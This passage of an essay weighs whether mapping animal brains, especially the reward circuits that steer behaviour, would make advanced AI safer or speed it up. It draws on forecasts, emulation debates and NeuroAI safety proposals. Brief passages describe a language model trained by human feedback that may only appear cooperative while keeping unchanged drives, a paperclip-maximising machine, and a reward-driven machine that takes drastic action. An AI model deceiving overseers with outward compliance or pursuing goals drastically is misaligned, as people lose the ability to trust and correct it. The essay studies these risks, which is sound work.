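Marblestone doubts that anyone needs to map every neuron. He estimates that the smaller set of maps he wants, in which the human map covers only the steering subsystem, would cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. Pursuing these maps makes much more sense than waiting for a complete human connectome, which is very unlikely to arrive in time to help build the first human-level AI.

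### What people expected in 2008 and 2013

Forecasters used to give brain research a bigger role. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) was the first detailed roadmap for copying a human brain in software. They divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scans and running the simulation, and they projected when computers would be powerful enough. They thought that if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour was enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulations of simple mammals ten to twenty years earlier.

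This puts the first emulated mammals around the 2030s, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. But the lack of data now looks like a more serious obstacle than the lack of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the rate at which scientists can record neural activity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and that teams have used GPU clusters to run greatly simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. Nobody has the measurements needed to make those simulations behave like a particular brain. The same group estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

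In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of AI researchers and theorists when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They published the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave even odds by 2040. The survey also asked which approaches might contribute most, and people could choose several:

| Approach | Share choosing it |
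|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |

Neuroscience got slightly more votes than neural networks, hardware and data, which modern language models are mostly built from. Emulation got 46 percent among people who attended conferences on general AI, but no votes from the 29 highly cited AI researchers who replied. Those researchers were right to expect little from emulation in the following decade, although 29 is a small sample and the longer-term question is still open.

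### The other schedule

AI has since become much more capable, and there is now some direct evidence that it speeds up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these estimates.

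OpenAI reported a similar trend in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

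Outside forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

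These dates conflict less than they seem to, because an AI that can do research on AI could exist years before one that outperforms nearly every lawyer, teacher and therapist. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR and OpenAI published their autumn evidence. But a target is a weak forecast, particularly from a company that benefits if people believe it, and being able to do tasks of a few hours is far from being able to run a research programme. Anyone planning a mapping project has to allow for both the early and the late dates.

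| Year | Milestone | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target |
| 2029 | First mouse connectome | Payne's prediction |
| 2033–2038 | First mouse connectome | Wellcome's goal |
| Around 2035 | Transformative AI | Marblestone's rough guess in 2025 |
| Around 2045 | First mouse connectome | Growth in map size since 2020 |
| 2047–2050 | AI ahead of top professionals in all non-physical work | Forecasting Research Institute's medians |

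Researchers would also need time to learn from a finished map. The first analyses can come quickly, since scientists published working simulations of the fly's brain in the same year as its connectome. Finding an algorithm that is new to engineers takes longer. The MICrONS data have been online for five years, and no one has found one in them. If a mouse map were finished in 2035 and the search took ten years, the result would arrive in 2045, just before the surveyed experts' median date and long after OpenAI's date.

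### AI as the mapmaker

The largest recent gains in connectomics have come from machine learning. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on people's corrections to the male fly's map. For one part of the proofreading, the model could deliver 90 percent of the value at 80 percent less cost, and it automated corrections that would have taken a person four years. Every map that people proofread provides training data for the next, which makes later maps somewhat easier to produce. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) has collected more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions, from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, for training automated proofreaders.

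How much further AI can speed up mapping depends on how much of the work is physical. Payne's adaptation of the Wellcome estimates allows 5 years for imaging, 2 for aligning and segmenting the images, and 7 to 15 for proofreading. If these stages ran one after another, and AI made the software and proofreading s times faster, the project would take

T = 5 + (2 + 7)/s years

using the shortest estimate for proofreading. With s = 1 that is 14 years. With s = 10 it is 5.9 years, and with s = 100 it is 5.1. After that, better AI hardly helps unless it also leads to faster microscopes, or somebody buys more of them. In practice the stages would overlap, which would save time too.

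AI research also has physical limits, since it needs chips and long training runs, but it doesn't require slicing and photographing a brain. An AI that could automate most of neuroscience could very likely automate much of AI research too. If AI progresses rapidly, it will therefore be hard to finish the map before human-level AI arrives, because the AI tools that speed up mapping would also speed up AI research. The exception is narrow software like PATHFINDER, which has already cut proofreading enormously though it is far from general intelligence. Mapping could stay ahead if tools of that kind kept improving while general AI slowed down.

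Neuroscience may mature only after advanced AI arrives, and because of it. Capable AI systems could design the experiments, trace the cells and search a connectome for patterns that no person would notice. That would be very good for medicine, but too late to show engineers how to build those systems.

### If the wait is ten years

Marblestone accepts much of this. Patel asked him how far off AI would have to be for the research to matter. Marblestone said that if AI takes over AI research within a couple of years, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, his work is "not super practical and relevant", and having a connectome might only slightly change what happens.

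He doesn't think that is the most likely outcome. His estimate is "more in the 10-year-ish range", partly because language models look so unlike brains, though he says he has no strong argument that they can't reach human-level intelligence. With a very large effort, neuroscientists could in ten years have stored and compared several mammals' connectomes and developed a basic account of their reward systems. He thinks a world with that knowledge would probably be different from one without it.

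Funding a brain map can make sense even for someone who isn't confident that human-level AI is at least ten years away. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AI takes long enough for a map to matter, and a 5 percent chance that the map then yields an idea that saves a year of work. The expected saving is 0.4 × 0.05 × 365, or about seven days. That is a small gain, but the $150 million cost is also small compared with the trillions of dollars going into GPUs, a comparison Marblestone makes. The 5 percent is a guess, though, and the results of using brain data in machine learning so far give no strong reason to raise it.

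Uncertainty about timing also affects what to pay for first. Better software will make tracing and proofreading cheaper every year, but somebody has to scan the tissue either way. A funder who wants maps within ten years could therefore scan brains now and leave most of the tracing until later. However, storing the scans is expensive. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues mention compression methods that shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would cut the cost to around $8 million, though the compressed images would have to keep the details that later software needs.

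## Whether faster brain mapping would make advanced AI safer or more dangerous

If a brain map brought human-level AI a week closer, most investors would welcome it, but many people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people actually want, would not, because they would have a week less to solve that problem. Some of them still favour mapping because they think the maps could help solve it.

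### Half-understood brains

People who worried about AI used to favor whole brain emulation. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to general AI. A copy of a decent person ought to have that person's values. Psychologists know something about choosing such people, and the copies could run fast enough to monitor any less human AI that followed.

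A two-day workshop after the 2011 summit was more wary. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes the group's best guess that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech", where WBE stands for whole brain emulation. The group was pessimistic about the alternative too, giving a roughly 14 percent chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first. It leaned against speeding up emulation because that work would, if anything, bring superhuman machines sooner, and it thought that having less time would worsen the odds. It also expected AI built on partial knowledge of the brain to arrive before a complete emulation.

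Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) develops that last point. A push towards emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates some of the cortex's organisation but not faithfully enough to count as an emulation. (Despite the name, it needn't run on neuromorphic chips.) In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before anyone made even a distorted copy of a human mind.

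*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) explains why Bostrom thought partly copying the brain was the most dangerous route to advanced AI. An AI designed from scratch may be orderly enough for engineers to give it the goals they choose. A faithful emulation of a brain is messy but comes with human compassion, while a partial copy is messy and lacks that compassion. Making a design more brain-like therefore makes it less safe at first, and safer again only when it is close to a true copy.

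Eth still wants emulation to come first, provided the research speeds it up more than it speeds up partial copies. Bostrom leaned the other way, because someone would eventually build more powerful AI from scratch anyway, so the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose AI from scratch carries a 30 percent risk of disaster and the emulation stage a 10 percent risk. If x is the risk that remains in the second transition, the total risk of going through emulation is

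1 − 0.9 × (1 − x)

This is lower than 30 percent only if x is below about 22 percent. Eth thinks that intelligent, ethical emulations with much more time to think could manage such a reduction. Nobody has data for any of these numbers.

One participant in the online discussion doubted that partial copies would come first, since a simulated neuron is about as far from a mind as a transistor is. Another replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for intelligence, and that the brain shows how to put them together. The results from Markram's group so far support the doubter, because their realistic simulated neurons didn't produce intelligence.

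### Drives before cortex

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, whose division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems Marblestone uses, argued that connectomics could make AI safer even if much other neuroscience makes it more dangerous. His argument has six steps:

1. Understanding the cortex's learning algorithm would help engineers build very capable AI. Understanding the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially the social ones, would help them make it benevolent.
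2. It would be much better to understand the drives first, ideally by many years. In the opposite order, people would have a powerful learner and might want it to feel compassion, but wouldn't know how to arrange that.
3. Neuroscience is heading for the opposite order. Most researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning regions. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, and rarely ask how the brain works out that something was rewarding.
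4. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, like a printout of a trained network's weights. Researchers already have a huge literature on cortical wiring, so more maps would add little about how the cortex learns.
5. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a tangle of small, largely innate circuits with separate jobs. Researchers have neglected most of them, so maps would add a lot.
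6. Faster mapping should therefore help with drives much more than with learning.

Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand of these cell groups and says that specialist laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first, though the experiments would still be needed. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes the larger plan, which is to work out the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them and install them in AI. Byrnes accepts that mapping might speed up AI a little but thinks the benefit outweighs that risk.

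### Pieces that others can use

Critics of emulation research agree that a complete human emulation would be valuable, but they object to the partial emulations that researchers would have to make first. An emulation needs working models of many kinds of cell, of the rules by which synapses change, and of slow processes such as changes in gene activity. Researchers will get these models one at a time and imperfectly, so they will have partial emulations long before a complete one. A partial emulation may lack whatever makes people kind and still contain a learning method that an AI company can use.

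The company could, for example, take an unfinished model of a mouse's cortex, enlarge it, and train it with ordinary machine learning. The project would be hard to keep secret because it would need many specialists for many years. It would bring its benefit only if it were finished, but it would become dangerous once some of the pieces worked. On this view, most projects would stall halfway and do only harm.

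Brain emulation becomes more dangerous when a team can't measure some part of the brain and trains a substitute to do the same job, because it is much easier to find a substitute that works than one that works the way a human brain does. In a small example, some of Lappalainen and colleagues' fly models got one cell type's preferred direction backwards but detected motion almost as well as the models that got it right. An emulated person could have a similar fault in a circuit for caring about others, and tests of ability might not reveal it.

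Some supporters of emulation want to reuse parts of the brain's design. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents emulations as tools for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Flourish, which is looking for the cortex's core algorithm, would presumably welcome such tools.

Byrnes agrees with much of this about projects that aim at full emulation. He disagrees about mapping on its own, which even some critics of emulation think might be harmless. Critics who mainly want to delay AI have reason to oppose anything that might speed it up. Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay AI indefinitely, so he will accept a small speed-up in exchange for real progress on alignment.

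### What existing maps suggest

Byrnes's claim that maps of the cortex reveal little about learning has held up well. The MICrONS data have yielded no new learning algorithm, and maps have so far revealed the most about innate circuits.

But the elephantnose fish map did help researchers model how a circuit learns. Marblestone, who wants maps partly to make AI safer, also promotes them as a way to choose between theories of how the cortex learns. If he is right about that, faster mapping would speed up AI more than Byrnes expects.

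There is less evidence that maps will explain drives. A fly extending its proboscis is a reflex, which is very different from loneliness or affection. The worm and fly models also worked less well where neuropeptides carry signals, and the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides. A map of the wiring alone could therefore miss much of what Byrnes wants to know. He would prefer maps that also show neuropeptides and their receptors.

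The argument about partial emulations is harder to test. Blue Brain's circuits and the fly models are partial emulations, and no AI company is known to have taken anything useful from them. Critics can reasonably answer that the models don't work well enough yet, but this also means the danger is probably not close. Nobody can say how good a model would have to be before it became dangerous.

### Where drives meet learning

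A laboratory can map the hypothalamus without mapping the cortex, as Marblestone proposes for the human brain, but the same microscopes and tracing software would work on a cortex. Funding for connectomics in general doesn't follow Byrnes's priorities. Marblestone and Payne point out that the existing cubic-millimetre maps cover cortex but not the deep structures most relevant to reward, and that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

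Drives are also hard to understand apart from learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives the example of songbirds. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own song sounds better than expected, and fall quiet when it sounds worse. The bird learned the standard it is trying to meet, and cortical areas supply the older reward circuits with the comparison. If people acquire their tastes and some of their values in a similar way, a map of the innate circuits would help explain why they learn from others, but not what they end up valuing.

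Reward circuits may also matter for making AI more capable. Byrnes thinks engineers need to know almost nothing about them to build a capable AI. But if Marblestone is right that built-in rewards work like a curriculum, a map of the brain's drives would also be useful to AI companies trying to build more capable systems, and making one would no longer be mainly safety research.

### Five brains from four species

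Marblestone and Payne have the most concrete plan for acting on this reasoning. They want Congress to give the National Science Foundation $30 million a year for five years. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and storage, and $100 million for running costs. They chose animals with contrasting social instincts:

- a male and a female laboratory mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs
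- a tree shrew, which is closer to primates and highly territorial
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies.

The team would label the reward circuits in the third year. In the fourth, it would map the three other species and invite alignment researchers to search the data for circuits that steer behaviour. Wiring that all the animals share probably serves a basic function, and differences in wiring might explain why one species bonds and another fights.

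Five brains are very few for this purpose. Voles and mice differ in much more than their mating habits, and with a single vole nobody could separate a feature of the species from a quirk of the individual. It would be better to compare several prairie voles with several meadow voles, a closely related species that doesn't form lasting pairs. Decades of research have linked pair-bonding in voles to the location of brain receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. Marblestone and Payne promise labels for cell types and the major neurotransmitters but not for these receptors, so their map could include every connection and still miss an important part of the difference.

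Naked mole-rats cooperate within their colony but attack members of other colonies, so an engineer who copied the circuit behind their cooperation would have to identify which parts to leave out. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so mole-rats would be a rather limited guide to them.

### Fitting a vole's drives to a language model

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. Typically, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then trains to earn high predicted ratings. Marblestone and Payne say this shapes the model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its internal drives unchanged, and they compare the possible result to a sociopath who has learned to appear cooperative. Reward circuits from mammals would give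 engineers a reference design for a better method.

It isn't obvious how language model developers would use the wiring of a vole's drives. A vole's circuits respond to the smell and touch of its mate, and a language model receives neither. The steering subsystem also guides a brain's learning from birth, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text before anyone rewards it for anything. Byrnes expects language models to level off before they transform the world, and he expects more brain-like AI to overtake them. If he is wrong, and the first human-level AI is developed from today's language models, the detailed wiring of a vole's drives will probably be of little use.

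General principles might transfer better. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that an animal has many rewards at once, that they change over its life, and that many are homeostatic, which means they shrink as the animal's need is met. A simple version is

reward = (n − x)² − (n − x′)²

where n is the amount needed, x is the amount before an action and x′ the amount after it. If n is 10, the first unit earns a reward of 19, the tenth earns 1 and the eleventh earns −1. A well-known thought experiment imagines a superintelligent machine that turns the whole world into paper clips because it always wants more. A machine with this reward would want only ten. It might still do something drastic to make sure that it never had nine.

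Engineers can write that formula without a brain map. They already have something like Byrnes's spider predictor, since the network that predicts human ratings turns simple signals into judgments about abstract topics. The brain's own rewards are not very hard to exploit either. The reward for food never fully saturates, and some researchers blame this, together with cheap and extremely tasty food, for the obesity epidemic.

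### Safety research without a map

Mapping the brain's drives is only one way neuroscience might make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by fifteen researchers including Marblestone, Payne and Zador, assesses eight proposals and favours those that improve safety without adding much capability. Detailed brain simulation needs large wiring maps, and the search for the brain's reward functions would benefit from them. Most of the other proposals rely on recordings, behaviour or theory.

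One aim is robustness to adversarial attacks. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault shows a photograph of his dog that a network correctly labels a chihuahua. After such an attack, the network labels it a microwave with high confidence. People aren't fooled this way, and Mineault concedes that nobody really knows why. Training networks on brain data has so far reduced the problem much less than ordinary adversarial training.

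Researchers have also tried to find the brain's loss functions by training networks on different tasks and checking which network best matches brain activity. They can't yet tell the candidate loss functions apart this way. By 2024, scores on nine sets of visual data had barely changed in six years. In another test, a network trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts just as well as one trained to predict the next word.

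Rewards may be easier to recover. If dopamine neurons report the error δ from temporal-difference learning, a researcher can rearrange that equation to get the reward:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

In the earlier example with a light, a bell and food, the bell already predicted 0.75 on the third trial, and the food caused an error of 0.25. Nothing followed the food, so the reward must have been the sum of the two, which is 1. In a real animal, the researcher would also have to estimate the predictions, and dopamine neurons carry mixed signals that depend on the animal's internal state.

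The proposal that best suits language models is to use neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside them. AI researchers have far better access to their networks than anyone has to a living brain, but full access may not be enough. Jonas and Kording had full access to a simulated microprocessor, and neuroscientists' methods still did not adequately explain how it processed information.

An AI that copied the human brain would also copy human faults. The survey acknowledges that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, so it recommends borrowing particular abilities and leaving out traits such as aggression and the desire for power. Nobody knows yet whether the brain circuits behind those abilities can be separated from the ones behind those traits.

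### If brains matter little to AI

The dispute over mapping depends on brain research having some influence on how engineers build human-level AI. Let q be the chance that it does, b the safety benefit of mapping in that case, and h the harm from speeding up AI. The expected effect of mapping is then

q × (b − h)

The likely dates for a mouse map and the modest results from brain data in machine learning suggest that q is small. A small q makes the question less important, but we can't infer from it whether mapping helps or harms, because it shrinks the benefit and the harm equally.

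*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* similarly argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI designed for the job, and that they aren't obviously more trustworthy. It roughly estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce risk by about three chances in a million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Most of that reduction comes from a scenario in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

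If the stakes for AI are that low, the medical case for mapping should matter more. Marblestone and Payne also want the maps for research on autism, schizophrenia and depression, in which subtle differences in long-range wiring may play a part. The maps would be worth funding for that research even if q were zero.
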